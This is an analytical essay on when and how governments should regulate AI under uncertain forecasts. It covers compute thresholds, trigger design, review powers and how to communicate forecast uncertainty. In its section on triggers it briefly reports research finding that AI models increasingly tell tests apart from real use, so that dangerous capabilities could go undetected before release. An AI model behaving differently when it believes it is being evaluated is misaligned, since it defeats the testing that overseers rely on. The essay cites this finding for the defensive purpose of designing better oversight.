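Illinois will also require independent audits. Legislators introduced a bill with the eventual law's name on 3 February 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). An amendment filed on 19 May put similar text into an older bill (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which legislators passed ten days later. The governor signed it in July, but the audits do not start until 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

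The last column of the table assumes that each measure must work for five years.

| Measure | Start | In force | Time to come into force | Decision span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | December 2023 | August 2025 | 20 months | 6.7 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months | 6.8 years |
| Illinois audits | February 2026 | January 2028 | 23 months | 6.9 years |
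| EU high-risk duties, first group | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 years | 12.3 years |

For the first three measures, a two-year forecast made when work began would have expired within four months of the measure coming into force. For the high-risk duties, it would have expired more than four years before they come into force. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added those rules later.

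### What each law assumes about future AI

A long decision span matters only for the parts of a law that depend on a forecast, and many don't. The EU's high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, so a hiring tool will need the same records whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The Commission proposed delaying these duties because technical standards were late, not because it had changed its mind about AI progress.

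The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* depends even less on a forecast. According to the legislature's findings, reporting lets the government monitor developers in case dangerous capabilities emerge. Such a law is useful whenever those capabilities arrive.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, leaves most of the forecasting to developers. It requires large developers to define the capability thresholds they consider dangerous, review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. This avoids fixing capability thresholds in the statute, where they could go out of date. But the auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed the rules and its own framework, so a developer with a badly chosen threshold could still pass.

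The compute thresholds depend most on assumptions about future AI. Illinois applies its rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York uses the same figure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A fixed number goes out of date in two opposite ways. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown 10- to 15-fold in the 20 months before the EU threshold took effect in August 2025. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If efficiency triples each year, as Alexander's review of the biological anchors model suggests, a developer could use about a sixth of the computing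 power at the end of those 20 months to match a model trained at the threshold at the start.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. By August 2025, it should have risen at least tenfold to keep singling out the largest models, but fallen about sixfold to catch every model with the same dangerous capability. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the first purpose, singling out the most advanced models. That makes sense if the danger comes from capabilities that no earlier model had, but a threshold raised for this purpose would let smaller developers reach last year's dangerous capabilities without crossing it.

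The EU can correct some of these errors case by case. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users and the tools it can operate. These exceptions make the policy more tolerant of a poorly placed threshold, because the threshold no longer decides every case.

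### Acting too early or too late

Officials also have to consider how serious each kind of error would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A simple calculation shows how unequal costs change the best date to act. Suppose each month that the licensing ministry's inspectors are ready too early costs $e$, and each month that they are late costs $l$. Let $p$ be the chance that a model with a task horizon above 40 hours has already appeared. Delaying by another month saves $e$ with probability $1-p$ and costs $l$ with probability $p$. The ministry should stop delaying when the two balance, which happens at

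$$p = \frac{e}{e+l}$$

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the inspectors should be ready by the time the chance that such a model exists reaches 10%. The table shows when each of these probabilities is reached, according to a forecast made in April 2025. The forecast starts from o3's 110 minutes and uses the 207-day doubling time, six yearly changes, and the earlier assumption that yearly surprises have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings.

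| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Chance that the model has appeared | Date to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | January 2029 |
| Equal | 50% | October 2027 |
| 9 times | 10% | January 2027 |
| 99 times | 1% | August 2026 |

The earlier date gives the ministry more room for forecast error. The central forecast for January 2027 is about 16 hours, so inspectors who are ready by then can cope even if the actual figure is 2.5 times as high. If they are ready only in October 2027, when the central forecast reaches 40 hours, they have no margin for faster progress.

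But unequal costs also make the decision depend on the least reliable part of the forecast. Someone who acts at the 1% point needs to know how likely very fast progress is, which is hard to estimate from a short record. The forecast in the table was probably too slow, since GPT-6 Astra could reportedly do a working week's tasks by September 2026, only a month after the 1% date and four months before the date for a ninefold cost. The ministry would have needed a wider distribution as well as a more cautious rule.

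People also disagree about the downsides of preparing early. Sarma and colleagues present arguments on both sides. Testing facilities and technical staff remain useful even if advanced AI arrives in 2050. But premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They warn that people can justify almost any level of precautionary spending by arguing that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early.

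The formula assumes that each month of delay does the same harm, which may be false for the worst risks. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before officials have complete information and may achieve little once the disease has spread. If late action achieves nothing, the ministry should prepare even earlier than the table suggests.

### Choosing a policy that works in many futures

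Robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, reduces the need for a single forecast. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in many futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They often judge a policy by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best option for that future.

Suppose the ministry has three options and considers two futures. The costs below are invented and include spending and harm, in millions of euros.

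| Option | Cost if progress is fast | Cost if progress is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all the inspectors now | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Wait | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Hire a small team and prepare to expand it | 45 | 12 | 15 |

The small team is never the cheapest option once the pace of progress is known, but it has the lowest maximum regret. It also has the lowest average cost if the chance of fast progress is between 11% and 55%. The ministry can therefore choose it without settling whether that chance is 20% or 50%, which well-informed forecasters might never agree on.

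The result depends on which futures the analysts include, and these never include a Big Surprise. Minimising the largest regret can also give too much weight to a far-fetched future, because the method doesn't account for how likely each future is. And some decisions have no middle option like the small team.

Sarma and colleagues apply a similar idea to policy as a whole. They separate investments that make sense no matter when advanced AI arrives from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline, and they time each policy according to the evidence it needs. The last column below adds what a forecast would have to provide for each kind of policy.

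| Policy | When to act | What it needs from a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government, model testing, tracking of trends | Now | Very little |
| Research funding, computing infrastructure, training of specialists | Continuously | Very little |
| Protection against dangerous capabilities | When tests demonstrate the capability, with preparations based on the shorter plausible timelines | The earliest plausible date |
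| Support for displaced workers | When job losses or wage effects appear, with the programmes built beforehand | Enough warning to build the programmes |
| Strict near-term safety requirements | Only if timelines are short | The date itself |

The row on displaced workers shows the limits of waiting for evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that benefit systems and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. If AI displaced many workers suddenly, a government that had waited to see job losses would have no programme ready.

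### Giving a policy a sell-by date

Officials can also plan to replace a policy before it fails. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) describes how to do this, using water management in the Rhine delta as an example. An action reaches its "sell-by date" when conditions change so much that it no longer meets its objective. Planners identify the condition, such as a certain rise in sea level, then use several scenarios to estimate when it might occur. They map which actions could follow each sell-by date, choose an action to start with, and watch for signs that they will soon need to switch.

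Suppose an agency tests the best models on tasks that take people up to 160 hours. The policy stops working when a model's task horizon reaches that length. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. From there, horizons reach 160 hours in January 2027 if they double every 89 days, in May 2027 if they double every 122 days, and in February 2028 if they double every 196 days. The agency can start writing longer tasks without knowing which rate is right, but it should have them ready by the earliest date.

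The approach suits a river delta better than AI. Sea level is fairly easy to measure, and planners usually have decades to raise a dike. In the AI example, the sell-by dates are 13 months apart, and the first comes only 11 months after the starting point. The first action can also make later ones harder. If a government exempts open models from its rules and later reverses the exemption, it cannot recall the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that developers have already released.

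### Triggers and the time to respond

A policy can use a trigger instead of an expiry date. A trigger is an observable result, chosen in advance, that starts a response or a review. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes one form, in which a developer whose model has a specified dangerous capability must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay the model if those safeguards are missing. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive.

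A trigger does not remove the need for a forecast, because the response takes time. Suppose the trigger is a task horizon of $h_T$ and the danger begins at $h_D$. With a doubling time of $D$, the warning time is

$$t_{\text{warning}} = D\,\log_2\frac{h_D}{h_T}$$

The time between crossing the trigger and reaching the danger has to be longer than the time needed to notice the result, decide what to do and carry it out. The table shows how low a trigger would have to be to protect against a danger that begins at 40 hours. The slow response takes 21 months, as long as New York's law took, and the fast one takes three months.

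| Doubling time | Trigger for a 21-month response | Trigger for a three-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.1 hours | 29 hours |
| 122 days | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 16 minutes | 20 hours |

The right trigger for a slow response depends heavily on the doubling time. At the fastest rate, legislators would have to start work when AI could do tasks that take a person 16 minutes, which most voters would find absurdly early. For a fast response, the right trigger is tasks that take a person 20 to 29 hours, at any of these rates. A government that passes the law, hires the staff and writes the procedures beforehand can respond fast, so much of the uncertainty about AI progress stops mattering.

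But somebody still has to notice that a model has reached a trigger. Between May and November 2026, METR's task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it would have missed every trigger in the last column. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Officials can reduce this risk by setting the trigger at the point where tests can no longer rule out the capability. Several companies did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards to new models when they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

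Sarma and colleagues point out that AI passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They therefore prefer triggers that start a reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

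Waiting for a review before acting makes sense for broad strategy, where a false alarm could be expensive. For a narrow danger with a known safeguard, it delays the response by the length of the review. A government could instead have the safeguard take effect by default and let the review cancel it, so that a slow or deadlocked review does not leave people unprotected.

### Powers to change the rules

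A legislature can also give an agency the power to update a law, as the EU did with its compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. This is much faster than passing a law, although the Commission must first decide that a change is necessary and draft it.

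New York gave rulemaking powers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed leaves any change to the compute threshold to the legislature, and requires a yearly report with recommended updates, starting on 1 January 2029. That is 31 months after the legislature passed the bill. In that time, the task horizon would grow about 30-fold if it doubled every 196 days and over 200-fold if it doubled every 122 days.

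Kolt and colleagues examined how four prominent AI governance frameworks could adapt and found that none specified what information would bring about a change. They do not consider this a defect in itself, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. But it lets an agency put off a difficult decision without breaking any rule. A fixed review date would help, as would a published list of results that require the agency to act or explain why it has not.

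A rule that is easy to update is also easy to weaken or abolish. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI after about 15 months. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment changed the test to annual revenue above $500 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Updates follow political pressure as well as evidence, and forecasts of AI capability do not predict that pressure.

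### Should forecasts guide policy at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They reason that these estimates are guesses, because no past event is similar enough to supply a base rate and no theory is good enough to calculate the risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist put the risk by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

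We cannot tell from a forecaster's record which guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who knows the true probability of every event but never reports one below 1%. Even with a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person does worse than someone who reports the true probabilities. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

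Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies much less to forecasts of AI capability. They consider these forecasts more achievable because the outcomes arrive often enough to show whether forecasters are skilled, though they warn that benchmarks predict real-world effects poorly. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

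A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would increase the risk, as they claim. The reader added that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is *high*. The objection is fair, because testing a policy only against negligible risk favours doing little.

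Others reply that declining to forecast is itself a bet, as the ministry's example shows. Waiting is its cheapest option on average only if the chance of fast progress is below 11%, so a ministry that waits because it distrusts all forecasts is acting as if it believed the chance were that low. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the costs in such a table are as uncertain as the probabilities. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that we often do not know whether a policy would help or harm, let alone by how much. That is a good reason to distrust the exact 11%, but the ministry must still choose between waiting and its other options.

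In practice, the two sides agree on several policies that don't require predicting when advanced AI will arrive. The essay lists "no regret" policies, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Illinois's law contains the first two, and Sarma and colleagues recommend similar investments in monitoring and expertise.

The important disagreement is over policies that help in one future and do harm in another. Limiting who can obtain powerful models might help contain a superintelligent AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would also concentrate power and make society less resilient. Releasing models openly has the opposite risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open releases for now and stay ready to change course. But a government can change course in time only if it responds faster than the danger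 grows, so their position also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

If-then laws could address part of the objection about legitimacy. A legislature could pass a restriction now that binds developers only after independent tests show a specified capability or can no longer rule it out. People who doubt the capability will arrive would give up little, and those who expect it soon would not have to wait two years for a law. Both sides would still have to agree on the test and who runs it.

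## How to tell decision-makers how far a forecast can be trusted

A legislature that writes a trigger or a review date into a law needs to know how long it can rely on the underlying forecast. Forecasters seldom provide this information. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, observed that climate scientists rarely explain how the policy relevance of their simulations changes as they look further ahead. Researchers have proposed several ways to explain this for climate forecasts, and most would also work for AI forecasts.

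### What a forecaster should disclose

Smith suggests in *Predictability and Understanding of Our Climate Risk* that every probability forecast from a model should also give, for each lead time, the probability of a Big Surprise, an event the model cannot produce. Thompson and Smith point out that a forecaster who takes a model's output at face value is implicitly judging the chance of a Big Surprise to be zero.

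For a straight-line forecast of AI capability, any trend break large enough to affect the decision is a Big Surprise. The illustrative table below uses the earlier estimate, which is based on one break in seven years and the Jeffreys prior. The last column shows how often a forecaster's 90% range would contain the result if every break pushed the result outside that range.

| Lead time | Chance of a trend break | What a 90% range would be worth |
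|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 81% |
| 1 year | 18% | 74% |
| 2 years | 31% | 62% |
| 5 years | 55% | 40% |

The last column is somewhat pessimistic because small or late breaks would leave the result inside the range. But the table leaves out other surprises, such as a test that stops working.

Forecasters should also name the relevant dominant uncertainty, the one most likely to change the decision. In passages Curry reprinted, Smith and Petersen warn that naming it is less useful if the forecaster buries it among smaller uncertainties that are easier to measure. Curry likes the idea but objects that it is often unclear which uncertainty dominates. A forecaster can at least compare the known ones by varying each in turn and checking whether the decision changes.

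Sometimes a model is no help, and decision-makers should be told so. Smith and Stern quote Robert FitzRoy, who wrote in 1862 that weather forecasters in doubt should use the words "Uncertain" or "Doubtful" without hesitation. A model that cannot supply trustworthy probabilities may still be useful as a warning. *Beyond Forecasting* (Smith, Wheatcroft and colleagues, 2018) proposes using models to identify when a rare, damaging event is possible and when it no longer seems plausible. METR's six-month ceiling for OpenAI's models served a similar purpose.

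Smith also recommends publishing a "Minority Opinion" with each large report on climate projections. This would suit reports on AI forecasts well, because the average forecast of experts who disagree by decades may describe a future that few of them expect.

### How the IPCC marked down its own models

In its *Summary for Policymakers* (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expressed less confidence in its warming projections than its models' results alone implied. Under the highest of its four emission scenarios, the models' 90% range for warming by 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the 1986–2005 level. The IPCC kept this range but called it "likely", defined as a probability of 66–100%, instead of "very likely" (90–100%), to allow for further uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models.

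Thompson and Smith interpret "likely" as about a two-thirds chance that the outcome will fall within the range, though strictly the term sets only a lower limit. On their reading, the chance of an outcome outside the range rises from 10% to about 33%. If the extra probability were split evenly between the two ends, someone building a sea wall would face about a 17% chance, instead of 5%, that warming exceeds 4.8 °C. The experts' judgement therefore mattered more than many refinements to the models.

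The adjustment was easy to miss, however, because the temperatures stayed the same and the explanation appeared in notes under a table. Anyone who copied the numbers without the word "likely" would still have too much confidence in them. The IPCC was clearer about sea level. It said that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could raise the sea substantially above the likely range this century, and that there was too little evidence to give probabilities for specific levels above that range.

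A forecaster would have to put the chance of a Big Surprise at about 26% to lower confidence in a 90% range to two thirds, assuming that every surprise falls outside the range. At the break rate used in the table, an AI trend forecast reaches a 26% chance of a surprise after about a year and a half, whereas the IPCC was looking more than 60 years ahead.

### False precision

A forecaster who gives an exact probability without good evidence for it can mislead people. In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey say that a report on uncertainty should be *faithful*, matching what the expert believes, and *complete*, covering every significant source of uncertainty. In their example, an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some event exceeds 0.65. An expert reports 0.70, and the official adopts the policy. If the expert believed only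 that the probability was between 0.6 and 0.8, a faithful report might have led to a different decision.

Parker and Risbey list ways for an expert to report an estimate, depending on how much she knows. The most precise is a full probability distribution. Less precise forms include a range with a rough probability, a range of plausible values with no probabilities, and the direction of change alone. The least precise is an admission that she knows almost nothing. They recommend that an expert who gives a distribution justify its ends and its shape, and choose a less precise form if she can't. They also recommend that she imagine the true value is 10% above the top of her range. If she can easily explain how that might happen, the range is too narrow.

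Parker and Risbey think an expert can recognise circumstances that make surprises more likely, even without knowing what would cause them: a complex system, limited knowledge of it, overconfidence, past surprises and new conditions. AI development has at least four of these, as the 2022 jump in mathematics scores and the rapid growth in computing power illustrate. An official who wants protection against any outcome with more than a 5% chance might therefore prepare for outcomes to which the forecast gives only 1%.

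Parker and Risbey also criticise the IPCC's markdowns. Readers often could not tell whether the markdowns allowed for unknown causes of surprise or only for known gaps in the models, and the IPCC did not always explain why it had stopped at "likely" instead of going down to "more likely than not".

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives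 the combined effects, in standard deviations, compared with showing only the single figure.

| | Numerical range | Sentence without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and barely affected trust in its source, while the vague sentence reduced trust more. In the migration experiment, people's opinions about immigration affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they responded to the uncertainty. The team then ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, in which adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust.

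*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which British participants read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Some also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, but it did not make the forecast seem more uncertain either, so some readers may not have taken it in. The paper also cites a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's trust in scientists. The evidence favours giving a range, but it comes from members of the public reading about the next few weeks or months, not from ministers planning years ahead.

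The width of a range also meant little to readers without context. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range around an unemployment figure, participants did not judge the figure to be noticeably more uncertain. An official may likewise not know whether a range of 8 to 47 hours is wide or narrow. Comparing the range with the tolerance would help her see whether the possible errors would change her decision.

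Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues report a large body of research showing that people interpret such words very differently. The IPCC's definitions of these words help readers who look them up, but printing the probability beside the word is safer. Readers found a figure labelled "estimated" no more uncertain than the same figure without the label.

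### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England long published *fan charts*, in which coloured bands of probability spread out around a central forecast. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and concluded in 2024 that the fan charts "should be eliminated", according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. The article adds that the bands had become increasingly wide. Bernanke wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to use more scenarios. investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024) reports that he also wanted it to describe uncertainty more qualitatively.

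Bernanke warned that small quarterly updates can delay recognition of a larger structural change. The same applies to AI, where a forecaster who adjusts a trend line slightly after each new model may take a long time to admit that the trend no longer holds.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It now examines its old forecasts in public, for instance in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In April 2026 it published no central forecast, as Taylor pointed out in *Central reservations*, a speech at the Bank. Reuters (2026) attributes this to uncertainty caused by the Iran war. The Bank instead described three scenarios. In the mildest, energy prices followed market expectations, households cut their spending, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. Even without a central forecast, the Bank's rate-setting committee voted 8–1 to keep interest rates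 at 3.75% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026).

Bernanke's advice does not necessarily conflict with the experiments in which vague words damaged trust more than numbers did, because the Bank's scenarios contain numbers and explain what would cause them, unlike the vague sentence that participants read. But an official who should act at a 10% probability cannot tell from three scenarios whether the probability has reached 10%. For AI, a range with a probability suits the months for which a trend forecast is valid, and scenarios suit the years after that.

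### How AI forecasts lose their caveats

METR's work includes most of the necessary caveats, but others can easily drop them when repeating it. The headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* leaves out that the task horizon is measured at a 50% success rate on mostly self-contained technical tasks. If the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a model with a 40-hour task horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 7 to 10 hours. "AI can usually finish a day's work" would describe the same model. A reader could also mistake the week for the time the AI spends working, when it is the time a person would need.

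*AI 2027* is a scenario, which can show how events might follow from one another, but many readers treat it as a prediction because its title gives a year and its chapters give months. Its two endings follow the same path until late 2027, so readers see only one pace of progress. The Bank's three scenarios avoid this because they differ from the start. Adding detail also makes a story less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

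In the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This range fits what the evidence can support four years ahead, and it corresponds to Parker and Risbey's range of plausible values without probabilities. An official can use it to check whether a policy works in all three cases, but needs a separate forecast with a shorter lead time to choose a date for hiring inspectors.

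Reducing a survey to one median year hides even more. The same AI Impacts survey gave medians of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, so readers would get a completely different impression depending on which date a journalist reported. Some medians are also conditional. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2050 if general AI arrives this century, but she sees a 20% chance that it won't. Her overall probability of general AI by 2050 is then 40%, so it would be wrong to report that she expects it by 2050.

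### Rewriting a bare extrapolation

Suppose that on 1 February 2026 an analyst tells the licensing ministry, "At the current rate, AI will be able to do a week's work by mid-November." She has started from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and assumed a doubling time of 122 days. The ministry's threshold is still 40 hours, and it accepts a 10% risk of being late. An illustrative statement with the missing information might read:

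> We expect that on 30 June 2026 the best public AI model will complete half of all self-contained technical tasks that take a skilled person about 18 hours. We see about an 80% chance that the true figure will be between 8 and 47 hours. You need inspectors only if the figure exceeds 40 hours, so our forecast can be too low by a factor of 2.2 without affecting your decision. The chance that it is too low by more than that is about one in ten. The forecast does not apply after 30 June, and we see an 8% chance that the trend will break before then. The main uncertainty for your decision is how capable today's best model already is. METR's present tasks are also too short to confirm a figure of 40 hours. We would no longer rely on this forecast if METR measured a model at more than twice the level that our trend gives for its release date, or announced that it could no longer measure the best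 models. We will review the forecast on 1 May, or within two weeks of either event.

The earlier error formula, with seven yearly changes and yearly surprises of 0.7 doublings, gives a 90% range of 8 to 47 hours once the uncertainty in METR's measurement is added. An 8% chance of a break lowers the probability that the true value falls in this range to about 83%, which the analyst rounds down to 80% because she has left out other surprises. The chance that a model has passed 40 hours reaches 10% in early July, so she makes the forecast valid until the end of June.

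To find which uncertainty matters most, she changes one input at a time. Doubling times of 196 and 89 days give forecasts of 12 and 29 hours for 30 June, both below the 40-hour threshold. Starting from the low and high ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 10 and 42 hours, so only the starting level could change the decision. A better measurement of the current model would therefore help the ministry more than a better estimate of the growth rate. From August the growth rate matters too, because the faster trend then passes 40 hours.

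The statement would have had mixed success. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, 1.8 times the trend's value for its release date and just short of the first warning sign. The second sign was METR's warning on 8 May about measurements above 16 hours. From it, the ministry would have learned, more than seven weeks before the forecast expired, that it could no longer rely on measurements to warn it in time. In late June, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied too widely to show whether a model had passed the threshold.

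The original sentence turned out well, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached that level by September. But the ministry could not have known from it in May that anything had changed. Good warning signs are also easier to choose in hindsight, although an analyst could already have seen in February that METR had few long tasks.

### Ignored warnings and excuses for delay

Officials may read the 18-hour figure and ignore everything else. But *Two-Way Communication with Decision-Makers on Uncertainties of Climate Science* (Smith, 2013) argues that most decision-makers, unlike many scientists, are used to uncertainty and conflicting values. The Bank's interest-rate vote supports this view, but central bankers are trained to work with forecasts and must decide on a fixed schedule. A busy ministry might well overlook an expiry date. Even METR let its six-month assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max expire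 before publishing its next report on an OpenAI model.

Better wording alone won't stop officials from ignoring the forecast's end date, so the ministry could decide in advance that it will, for example, start hiring inspectors if nobody replaces the forecast by 30 June. Officials who disliked that plan would then have a reason to commission a new forecast.

The other danger is that opponents of a policy will quote the doubts and leave out the risk. This has happened with climate change. *The Economics of Climate Adaptation* (2024) reports that policymakers have used uncertainty to justify inaction, and quotes the term "policy paralysis" for the result. *Uncertainty in Climate Science* (2021) discusses a 2017 US report that found that human activity was the dominant cause of recent warming. One response to the report stressed the "remaining uncertainty" about how sensitive the climate is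 to greenhouse gases.

Smith accepts that admitting doubts can help vested interests, but he worries more about the trust scientists lose by hiding them. He raises the same concern in his work with Petersen, where the two add that overselling models creates a new generation of justified sceptics. Hiding doubts about AI forecasts would be especially unwise because the forecasts can be checked within months, and critics would soon find the errors.

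Smith and Stern emphasise that large uncertainty does not mean a risk is small. They would ask people who favour delay for evidence that the risk is very small. Scientists could discuss whether the probability is below half a percent instead of arguing over its exact value. According to Smith and Petersen, regulators require the financial sector to consider risks of a similar size (1 in 200).

Uncertainty in a forecast can be a reason to act sooner. If the ministry's analyst treated METR's measurement as exact, the forecast would give about a 2% chance of a model above 40 hours on 30 June. Including the measurement error raises that chance to 9% and moves the date when it reaches 10% from early August to early July. The ministry should therefore have its inspectors ready about a month earlier.

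This argument can also be abused. Supporters of a strict rule could exaggerate the uncertainty until almost any disaster seemed possible, which is the problem Sarma and colleagues see in precautionary spending. A published method and a record of past errors would make exaggeration in either direction easier to detect. The ministry would still have to decide for itself how bad a late inspector is compared with an early one.
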